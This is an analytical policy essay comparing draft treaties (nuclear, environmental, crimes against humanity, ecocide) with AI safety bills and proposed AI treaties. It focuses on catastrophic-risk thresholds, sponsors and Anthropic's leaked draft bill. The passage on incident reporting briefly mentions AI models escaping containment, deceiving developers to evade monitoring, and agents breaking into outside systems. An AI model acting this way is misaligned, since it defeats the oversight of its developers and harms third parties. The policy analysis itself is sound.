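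The treaty may also contain a drafting error. New Paradigms Forum's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* points out that the ban on assistance could stop a nuclear-armed member from helping another country dismantle its weapons, although only such a member would have the expertise to do it safely. The model convention made exceptions to its bans on holding and transferring weapons. Drafters who write out the procedure for destroying a warhead are more likely to notice that somebody must be allowed to handle it.

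An article summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center replies that these critics misread the treaty, which is meant first to stigmatise nuclear weapons and then to build institutions. Mukhatzhanova (2017), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, likewise thought the negotiators did not expect quick cuts in arsenals. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the treaty has not eliminated a single warhead, but not to the complaint about safeguards, which apply to the treaty's current members.

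The longer text also had a gap here. The 80-page model convention relies on a "Verification Annex" for the standards of declarations, inspections and destruction, but the drafters never wrote this annex, which was the most difficult part.

The ban treaty's members have been filling in the details since it took effect in 2021. At their first meeting they set a ten-year limit for destroying a member's weapons, five years shorter than the model's. They also created a scientific advisory group and a working group on the future authority, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*. Nobody can test these arrangements until a nuclear-armed country joins. The first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration and nine decisions. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported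 that members agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

### The Global Pact for the Environment

The Global Pact for the Environment was short and had a far more powerful sponsor than the nuclear convention. The Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, gathered about a hundred lawyers from many countries to write it, and they published its 26 articles in June 2017. Most of the articles restated principles that governments had already accepted in non-binding declarations, such as that polluters should pay for damage and that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to delay action against serious harm. The pact would have made these principles binding in every area of environmental law and given everyone a right to a healthy environment. President Emmanuel Macron took it to the United Nations that September.

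In May 2018 the General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to set up a working group, with the United States and Russia among the five. The vote gave the pact's supporters less than it seemed to, because the mandate did not make the French text the base text. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–20 March 2019* (2019), the group was to consider possible gaps in environmental law and then, "if necessary", whether a new instrument was feasible. So although the supporters already had a complete draft treaty, they first had to show that existing law had gaps.

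The group met three times in Nairobi in 2019 and, early on 23 May, agreed to recommend a political declaration for 2022 instead of a new treaty. The Global Pact for the Environment campaign called this a "serious setback" and said that states had retreated from the co-chairs' proposal despite the good will of most delegates. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Wednesday, 22 May 2019* (2019) reports that one of the co-chairs, Francisco Duarte Lopes of Portugal, conceded that it was a "weak result but consensual". IISD reported that non-governmental groups accused the countries most responsible for environmental damage of trying to "kill the process".

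The existing text probably made it easier to oppose the pact. Without it, a working group on gaps might have found a few that nearly everyone wanted to fill. With the 26 articles already in circulation, a government that admitted to any gap risked being told that the pact was the remedy. It could instead object to binding general principles without discussing any specific environmental problem. In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution, a narrower subject that nobody had tied to a complete draft in this way, although those talks later ran into serious trouble.

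However, the pact might well have failed without a text. The working group decided by consensus, so a few determined governments could block anything. Chabason and Hege (2019), in *Failure of the Global Pact for the Environment*, attributed the outcome partly to the geopolitics of the time. They also saw an advantage in it, since governments would have time to enforce existing environmental law.

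One of the pact's ideas, a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, did better on its own. The General Assembly recognised the right in July 2022 with no votes against. The resolution is not binding, and campaigners had been working for the right independently of the pact.

### Crimes against humanity

Genocide has had its own treaty since 1948, but crimes against humanity, such as the systematic murder or deportation of civilians, have none. The International Criminal Court can try people for them, but its statute does not require countries to extradite suspects to one another. In 2008 Leila Sadat, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, started an initiative to write the missing treaty. Cherif Bassiouni, who had helped coordinate the Siracusa draft for the criminal court, sat on its steering committee. The group published a complete text of 27 articles in 2010.

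The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2014 and finished its own 15 draft articles in 2019. The university's text was well known by then, but it is hard to tell how much the Commission took from it. In both texts, the definition of the crime comes almost word for word from the court's statute, and the extradition rules draw on earlier treaties. The clearest difference is that only the university's text would have created a permanent body to monitor the treaty. The initiative's main achievement was probably to persuade people that the treaty was worth writing.

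The General Assembly's legal committee then discussed the articles for five years without deciding what to do with them. In late 2024 it agreed by consensus to hold a treaty conference. *Crimes Against Humanity News*, from Washington University in St. Louis, credited Mexico and The Gambia with leading the effort.

A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and reviewed the Commission's articles so that governments could prepare amendments. Xinhua's *Preparatory Committee For UN Conference On Crimes Against Humanity Opens 1st Session* reported that opposition from Russia and others delayed the choice of the committee's officers. Governments had until 30 April to propose amendments. The UN is to compile these into a consolidated text for the conference, according to the Global Initiative Against Impunity's *A Promising Start*. The committee meets again from 12 to 15 April 2027, and the conference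 will sit for three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029.

The Commission's articles therefore have only limited protection from changes. If the compilation resembles the one for the criminal court, delegates could face a text full of brackets in 2028. They are also discussing institutional arrangements again, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention*, so a monitoring body could return to the text 18 years after the professors proposed one.

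### Ecocide

The smallest of these drafts defines one crime. In 2021 Stop Ecocide International, a campaign group, convened a panel of 12 lawyers to define ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, for the International Criminal Court. Under their definition, a person commits ecocide by an "unlawful or wanton" act, knowing that it is substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term.

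Suppose a company director approves dumping mine waste into a river, knowing that it will probably poison the whole valley for decades. If the dumping is illegal, the director has committed ecocide. If local law allows it, a prosecutor must show that the act was wanton, meaning that the director recklessly disregarded damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. A judge would then have to weigh the damage to the valley against benefits such as jobs and copper.

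Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, debate whether the definition of ecocide is too broad, too vague or incomplete, and whether it suits a court designed mainly to deal with harm to people. These doubts are serious, but anyone can join the debate after reading one paragraph.

On 9 September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the International Criminal Court's statute. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the court, confirms that they used the panel's definition. The Democratic Republic of Congo later supported them. *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, in The Brussels Times, quotes Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, as saying that the initiative had moved "at rocket speed".

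That is true of how quickly states took up the idea, but less true of the amendment. The proposal is still with the court's Working Group on Amendments, and the members have not voted on it. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists it after proposals from six other countries, including Trinidad and Tobago, which in 2009 again asked the court's members to cover drug trafficking. If the members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them must vote for an amendment to adopt it. Even after adoption, a new crime binds only the members that accept it.

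### Detail, sponsors and great powers

| Draft | How much it contained | Main government sponsors | Opposition from major powers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons convention, 1997 and 2007 | About 80 pages, with timetable and agency | Costa Rica, Malaysia | Most nuclear-armed states | Never negotiated |
| Nuclear ban outline, 2014 | A list of elements | A majority of the General Assembly | All nine nuclear-armed states | A similar treaty is in force, without them |
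| Global Pact for the Environment, 2017 | 26 general articles | France | United States, Russia | No treaty; a political declaration |
| Crimes against humanity, 2010 | 27 articles | Mexico and The Gambia, for the Law Commission's later text | Russia | Conference in 2028 and 2029 |
| Ecocide, 2021 | One clause and its definitions | Vanuatu, Fiji, Samoa | United States, Russia and China are outside the court | Awaiting a decision |

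Governments backed every draft, so a lack of sponsors does not explain any of the failures. France, the strongest sponsor, had the clearest defeat. Detail does not fully explain the failures either, because the pact failed even though it was not detailed.

The nuclear drafts offer the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the subject and most of the opponents were the same. Leaving out the detail did not bring in any nuclear-armed country. If anything, the convention had a little more support among them. China, India and Pakistan regularly voted for General Assembly resolutions calling for negotiations on one, which had no consequences for them as long as Washington and Moscow were opposed, and then stayed away from the ban talks. The short text did let the other countries finish. They negotiated for about four weeks in total, and could hardly have written inspection rules for warheads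 in that time without any nuclear-armed country taking part.

The opponents' power depended on the decision rule. In 2017 the nuclear powers could not stop a majority of the General Assembly from negotiating without them, but in Nairobi a handful of governments could block the pact because the working group needed consensus. Before choosing between a long and a short draft, a group should probably find out whether its forum will decide by majority or by consensus.

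### Where detail does harm and where it helps

The more figures a draft contains, the more governments have to disagree about early on. The nuclear convention's timetable gave no allowance to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so they would have had to destroy all their weapons within five years unless the agency's council let them keep a few for longer. Governments that might have agreed on the goal would have had to argue about this from the start. The ban treaty's negotiators avoided the argument by letting a later meeting set the deadline.

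Figures also go out of date. In 2007 it was reasonable to give China the same ceiling as France and Britain. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads, about twice France's total and well over twice Britain's. Short provisions can have the same problem. The ban treaty used a single sentence to fix each member's safeguards at their level on a particular date, and changing that would now take an amendment.

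A text can also become identified with the people who wrote it. The pact was France's project, and a government could vote against it for reasons that had little to do with the environment. Among nuclear campaigners, the convention came to stand for one generation's strategy, which made it hard to discuss on its merits. The evidence for this harm is mostly anecdotal, and governments rarely admit to opposing a text for this reason.

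Once one group has published a draft, others may publish theirs. UCLA Law's *Ecocide* describes a second group of lawyers that began work on the crime in 2020 and issued its own report. The second report did little damage because the group's leader, Kate Mackintosh, also sat on the 2021 panel and supported the states' proposal. Rival texts are more dangerous when they come from opponents. In 2016 the governments that wanted "building blocks" could present a whole alternative programme without rejecting disarmament.

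The benefits are clearest for small countries. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa have few lawyers available to work on a court in The Hague, yet they could submit a precisely worded amendment because experts had already debated words like "wanton". A finished definition also let critics discuss whether it was right, rather than whether ecocide could be defined at all.

Detail also settles points that governments have no strong wish to reopen. By using the court's existing definition of crimes against humanity, the professors and the Commission made it likely that states would spend their time on the new obligations. Leaving existing wording alone can also preserve a bad choice, as it did with the definition of piracy, but the risk is usually worth taking for a group that wants a treaty. In these cases, detail helped most where states had already accepted similar wording elsewhere, and least where the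 necessary facts were held by governments that had refused to take part.

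## AI bills and draft treaties written by outside groups

Three US states now have laws on the most capable AI models, all close to a Californian text that outside groups sponsored. Other outsiders have written complete federal bills and treaties, but most of these have not been put forward by any government or legislator.

The wording is easiest to trace through one clause, the definition of catastrophic risk. AI safety bills usually include this definition, which sets how much death, injury or damage counts as catastrophic, and their main duties apply only to harm on that scale. Versions of the clause have appeared in bills in California, New York, Illinois and Congress, and in October 2026 its figures appeared in the bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers.

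### One definition in eight texts

The definition of catastrophic risk that others copied is in SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

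SB 1047, California's earlier attempt, had a similar list but different thresholds, which ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* describes.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the clause controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Which models a company must not release |
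| New York RAISE Act, as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Which models a company must not release |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, "arising from a single incident" | Which risks a company must assess and report |
| RAISE Act, as amended, 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The same, with a yearly outside audit |
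| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, in one incident or many | The same, with licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, "arising from a single incident" | The same, with licensed evaluators for the largest companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | When a court may block a model |

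The list of causes has changed little since 2024, when SB 1047 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits on its own. The state laws and both federal bills apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold used in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

The thresholds kept changing until California enacted SB 53, and since then every drafter in the table has used California's figures. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 to match. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the company had taken its threshold directly from Californian law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). SB 53 opens with 16 findings on why California wanted the law, but they include no reason for choosing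 50. The number probably lasted, like the 18 judges in the International Criminal Court's statute, because few people had a reason to prefer another.

The thresholds have had very different legal effects, though. Under SB 1047 and New York's first version, a company could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of harm on this scale. Under SB 53, the threshold only determines which risks a company has to write about, so a higher threshold means the public gets fewer reports. In Anthropic's draft, it limited the government's power to stop a model, so the Commerce Department could not have used that bill against a model that threatened 40 people.

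The words "single incident" can also determine whether a risk counts as catastrophic. Suppose a model acting alone empties 40,000 bank accounts over a year, taking $50,000 from each, for a total of $2 billion. Under the Great American AI Act's definition, a foreseeable risk of this would be catastrophic. Under SB 53, a company could argue that these were 40,000 incidents, each too small to count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the federal draft with the state laws, notes that the phrase was missing from the federal draft. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act included it.

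The federal drafters plainly had a state text in front of them. SB 53 lists the crimes a model might commit as "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense", and the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists the same four crimes in the same order, with the same odd addition about false pretense. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) numbers its definitions, but other clauses mistakenly refer to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" means definition 12. An earlier version presumably had lettered definitions, as Californian statutes do, though that doesn't establish who wrote it.

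### What the Californian sponsors gave up

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, carried both SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047* (April 2024) lists three outside sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a group concerned with extinction risk; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode. The analysis does not identify who wrote which clause.

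The April version required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping to make a weapon that caused mass casualties. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule out the danger, it had to build in a way to shut the model down completely, follow a written safety protocol, and not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued standards and reviewed the certificates. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

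Companies got much of this changed. Legislators removed the threat of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. The April text had covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or with comparable abilities, but the version that passed covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes, and said afterwards that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it. Wiener told reporters that the amendments did not reflect every point the industry raised, and called the result "reasonable, light-touch", according to Fortune (2024).

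Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for something risky. He then convened a group of experts, who published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. The sponsors' second bill, SB 53, was meant to implement that report, which gave it an expert endorsement that the first bill had lacked.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was not a sponsor this time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) names Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. It describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists the cuts that legislators had made to satisfy opponents, among them:

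- They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue at which a company faces the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took contractors out of the protections for whistleblowers.
- They let companies keep their assessments of risks from internal use out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries instead.
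- They narrowed the kinds of safety incident that a company must report.

Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. The committee did not record who asked for which cut.

The sponsors kept a duty for large developers to explain how they manage risk. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The law sets no standard that the framework or the model has to meet. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, which suggests how far the bill had moved from SB 1047.

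The change to incident reporting was a small cut with large effects. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model under test broke out of its isolated environment and got into another company's server without hurting anybody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026 AI agents did break into outside systems, and a rule based on injuries was poorly suited to those incidents. Both federal bills count any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

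### Why companies wanted identical state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. In early July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

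OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Lehane said in September 2026 that states should agree on the same safeguards, which would create a national baseline in practice, and that Congress could then write that baseline into federal law. Companies that dislike state regulation usually ask Congress to override it, and OpenAI itself argued in 2024 that frontier safety rules should be federal.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws must have had a lot to do with the change. If states were going to legislate anyway, a company was better off with one set of definitions than with fifty. SB 53 also cost little to comply with. According to its findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the law mostly required them to continue, and required the same of rivals who had not started. The law lets a developer follow a federal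 reporting rule instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services designates the federal rule as equivalent or stricter.

OpenAI presents this as more than a defensive move. Lehane wrote that common rules should still be able to change, and the company supported the Illinois law and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. It also endorsed four more California bills, some of which it had previously declined to back. One of the four would designate qualified organisations that can assess AI risks, and another would register AI auditors.

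The laws have not stayed identical. New York cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and required large developers to file ownership information with the state. Illinois kept the 72-hour deadline and added the audits that California had dropped. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance with the Illinois law. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that neither California nor New York had a comparable requirement. In Illinois, the fine for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. The state also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

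The outside audit requirement that California's sponsors gave up in September 2025 became law in Illinois less than a year later, and the Illinois audits are due to start two years earlier than California's would have. By then both federal bills also required outside audits. An outside group that loses a provision in one state has good reason to keep the wording, because the next state will start from the same template and may have fewer opponents of the provision.

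Illinois had competing bills. One used the term "critical risk" for a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" arising from a developer's "development, storage, or deployment" of a model, which is almost the same as SB 53's wording with a different label. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have lapsed as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

### What the federal drafts contained

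The Great American AI Act covered more than frontier models. Its four parts dealt with AI safety, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, and the commerce secretary to study whether the government pressures AI companies over what their models produce.

On safety, the draft adopted most of the state template. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft went further than the states on audits, requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation within a year and every six months after that. The auditors would check whether the company had followed the rules and whether its precautions were good enough.

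For that second question, the draft supplied a standard that no state law has. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An auditor would have to compare benefits such as faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed way to do that. Under the ecocide definition, judges would have to make a similar comparison between jobs and poisoned rivers, but they would at least be looking at damage that had already happened or was close.

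In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum thought that the laws of California, New York and Illinois were the most at risk of being blocked, and that the line between developing a model and deploying it would be hard to draw. A state rule on chatbots, for instance, might require a company to train its model differently.

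The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups, but called it the best chance yet of significant federal action. Steinhauser, a campaigner quoted by ArcaMax, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Obernolte and Trahan then took the safety part and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, with four more cosponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The licensed assessments now applied only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers needed an ordinary yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The bill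 also let a new Commerce Department official write regulations, including minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The official may raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The sponsors were evidently worried about catching small companies as computing gets cheaper. But developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could then lower it. In its own policy paper from June 2026, Anthropic expected this and suggested adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

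### Anthropic's draft bill

That paper, Anthropic (2026), is a set of recommendations rather than a bill. Cimino said that congressional offices wanted to know what it would look like as legislation, so the company wrote a legislative version and shared it with a few of them. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. At first a spokesperson described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

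The two documents differ on most of the points that critics cared about:

| Question | Anthropic's recommendations, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model | The government should publish standards, explore licences and perhaps assign evaluators at random | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| When federal law overrides state law | Only if the federal rules match the strongest measures in the paper | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
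| Who can stop a dangerous model | Several options, from an agency's own orders to lawsuits | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| How the rules keep up | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may write further rules | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Hashim gives the fullest account of how hard it would have been to block a model under the draft. The Commerce Department would have had to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would have decided every question "without deference" to either. The judge also had to consider how a blocking order would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. It would also have stopped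 state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this in its paper four months earlier, calling it "evaluator shopping". Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk had 72 hours to report it, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) noted that this period would begin only when the assessment was finished.

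Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful test. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Mowshowitz answered that some AI failures cannot be undone, so the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz also thought the government already did this in practice, without proper procedure, and that a formal power with a quick right of appeal would be better for everyone. The second argument seems stronger because it also addresses the company's fear of arbitrary treatment.

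Cimino's defence of the thresholds was accurate about the figures but not about the whole clause. California's law covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones, and serious crimes as well as cyberattacks. The draft let a court block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, and the danger had to be imminent. Mowshowitz admitted that the complaints about high thresholds had been just as valid before October. People seem to have noticed the problem mainly because the figures now limited a court's power to block a model.

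Hashim thought parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. These provisions got little attention once the rest had leaked. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. It also accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

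Mowshowitz called the draft a template or anchor, and objected to the company offering it so late in the year. By early December, the three main bills in Congress had taken the opposite position from the draft on both blocking models and state laws, though the elections influenced this more than the leak did. The company lost its credibility with safety groups over a text that brought nobody closer to its position. It would have had much less to explain if it had stopped at the paper it published in June.

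### Bills that found no sponsor

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete federal bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have sorted AI systems by level of concern, required permits for the more dangerous ones, and created an agency with emergency powers to enforce these rules. No member of Congress introduced it, and the group ran out of money the following year.

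Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would also require a licence before release. Nothing suggests that its drafters used the 2024 text, and licensing was familiar from medicines and nuclear power long before either bill. The Center for AI Policy probably foresaw where the debate would go, but Congress was not yet worried when the group wrote its bill, and the group closed before it could offer the text again.

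People who wanted fewer state laws also wrote bills. In 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, published statutory language that combined transparency duties for the largest developers with limits on state regulation. The Great American AI Act combined similar measures, but so many people had proposed this combination by then that the similarity is weak evidence that the act borrowed from Ball. His draft did give supporters of a federal override a more specific proposal to defend than the blanket ban on state regulation that the Senate had rejected.

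### Draft treaties

The treaty drafts are much more ambitious than any of these bills. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which they offered as a template. Its main article would ban training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing. The draft also provides for emergency plans and whistleblower protection, but leaves the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

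Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can yet build a superhuman AI without it killing everyone. The book's website has a draft treaty with notes citing earlier agreements as precedents for its articles. This practice, taken from the expert codes, is useful because it shows diplomats that governments have accepted similar terms before.

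Researchers at the same institute published a fuller version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. The ban would start at a hundredth of the computing at which the American state laws begin to apply, so it would prohibit models that SB 53 requires companies to report on.

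Members would check on one another mainly by tracking AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor of the time, would have to be in a monitored facility. This limit is low enough that someone hiding a cluster just under it could not train a banned model quickly. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would have to run at full speed for about 60 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24 operations.

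The agreement would also restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build, because better methods reduce the computing power needed and so weaken the cap. Research is much harder to check than chips, since an idea can be stored on a laptop. The authors acknowledged that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it did not exist. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once.

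No government appears to have put forward any of the three treaties. The 2025 agreement most resembles the model nuclear weapons convention, because both require detailed inspections and depend on the powers that have most to give up. One advantage it has over the convention is that a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. It also includes verification rules instead of leaving them for later. But it goes out of date faster. The convention's figures took years to become outdated, while a computing limit written in 2025 may already be too high for the methods of late 2026.

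The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has published the key elements of a treaty on autonomous weapons rather than a finished text. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule led landmine campaigners to seek a treaty elsewhere. In 2013 the British group Article 36, which later wrote the outline for the nuclear ban, called for "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that shaped the debate.

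Most governments came to accept some version of that idea, and the chair's working text referred to human judgement and control suited to the context. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of the three against. But the expert talks under the convention require consensus, so even a large majority cannot produce a treaty there, and a more detailed draft from the campaign would not have changed that.

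## Should AI safety groups write detailed provisions now?

People who want AI safety groups to draft more can cite SB 53, whose wording now appears in three states' laws and two federal bills, while skeptics can cite the draft bills and treaties that no legislator or government ever put forward.

### The case for drafting now

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, argued at length for drafting detailed provisions. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and listed eleven policies that, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had worked out in usable detail. One was an antitrust waiver to let AI companies meet and agree on safety standards. A legal research group had proposed it in 2021, but four years later nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Legislators have little time to choose among options, so Green-Lowe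 thought a three-page bill would get further with them than a paper weighing possibilities.

Drafting also forces the drafter to make decisions. Congressional staff kept asking the Center for AI Policy which department would run its proposed safety office. The group found that NIST, the federal standards institute, did not want to enforce anything, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. All three of the leading bills in December 2026 put the regulator in the Commerce Department, though their drafters may well have made that choice independently.

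However, several of Green-Lowe's eleven gaps are gaps in knowledge. The group never settled how much insurance AI developers should have to carry, and Green-Lowe knew of no firm estimate of what it would cost to build tracking features into AI chips. Anyone drafting either policy would have to leave the number blank, so the list supports applied research about as much as drafting. The Center for AI Policy did write a complete bill, but it found no sponsor.

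Other advocates want bills ready before a "warning shot", an AI accident that frightens the public but does no lasting damage. They fear that lawmakers under pressure will otherwise choose a rule that sounds good but does harm, such as a strict limit on releasing models that leaves companies free to train stronger ones in private. Sceptics reply that such a limit would also slow training by cutting companies' revenue. A group needs to settle this disagreement before it can decide which bill to prepare.

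Having a bill ready also saves less time than its supporters suggest. In May 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with massive support would need at least six to nine months to pass. The agency would then have to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply, which would take until about October 2027. Drafting the bill in advance shortens only the first of these stages. Safety groups might save more time by drafting the rules and test procedures that the agency will need, which few people seem to be doing.

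Supporters of early drafting also expect companies to write the text if nobody else does. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company's chief executive met congressional leaders and the Great American AI Act draft came out that same week. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had made little progress while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

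But a company that writes a text does not always get its way, as Anthropic found in October. Hashim showed how weak the company's draft was by comparing it with the FRONTIER Act. A strong public text is therefore useful for comparison even if it never passes. The comparison worked because the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties. A bill that existed only on a campaign group's website would have been easier to dismiss.

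### The case against

The most common objection is that AI changes too fast for detailed law. One critic of the Center for AI Policy's bill expected its threshold of 10^26 computing operations to catch models it wasn't meant for at first, and later to miss dangerous models trained more efficiently. The critic wanted regulators to set such numbers. Green-Lowe answered that the bill already let the agency's head rewrite every technical threshold, and that waiting would not help because the technology would only change faster.

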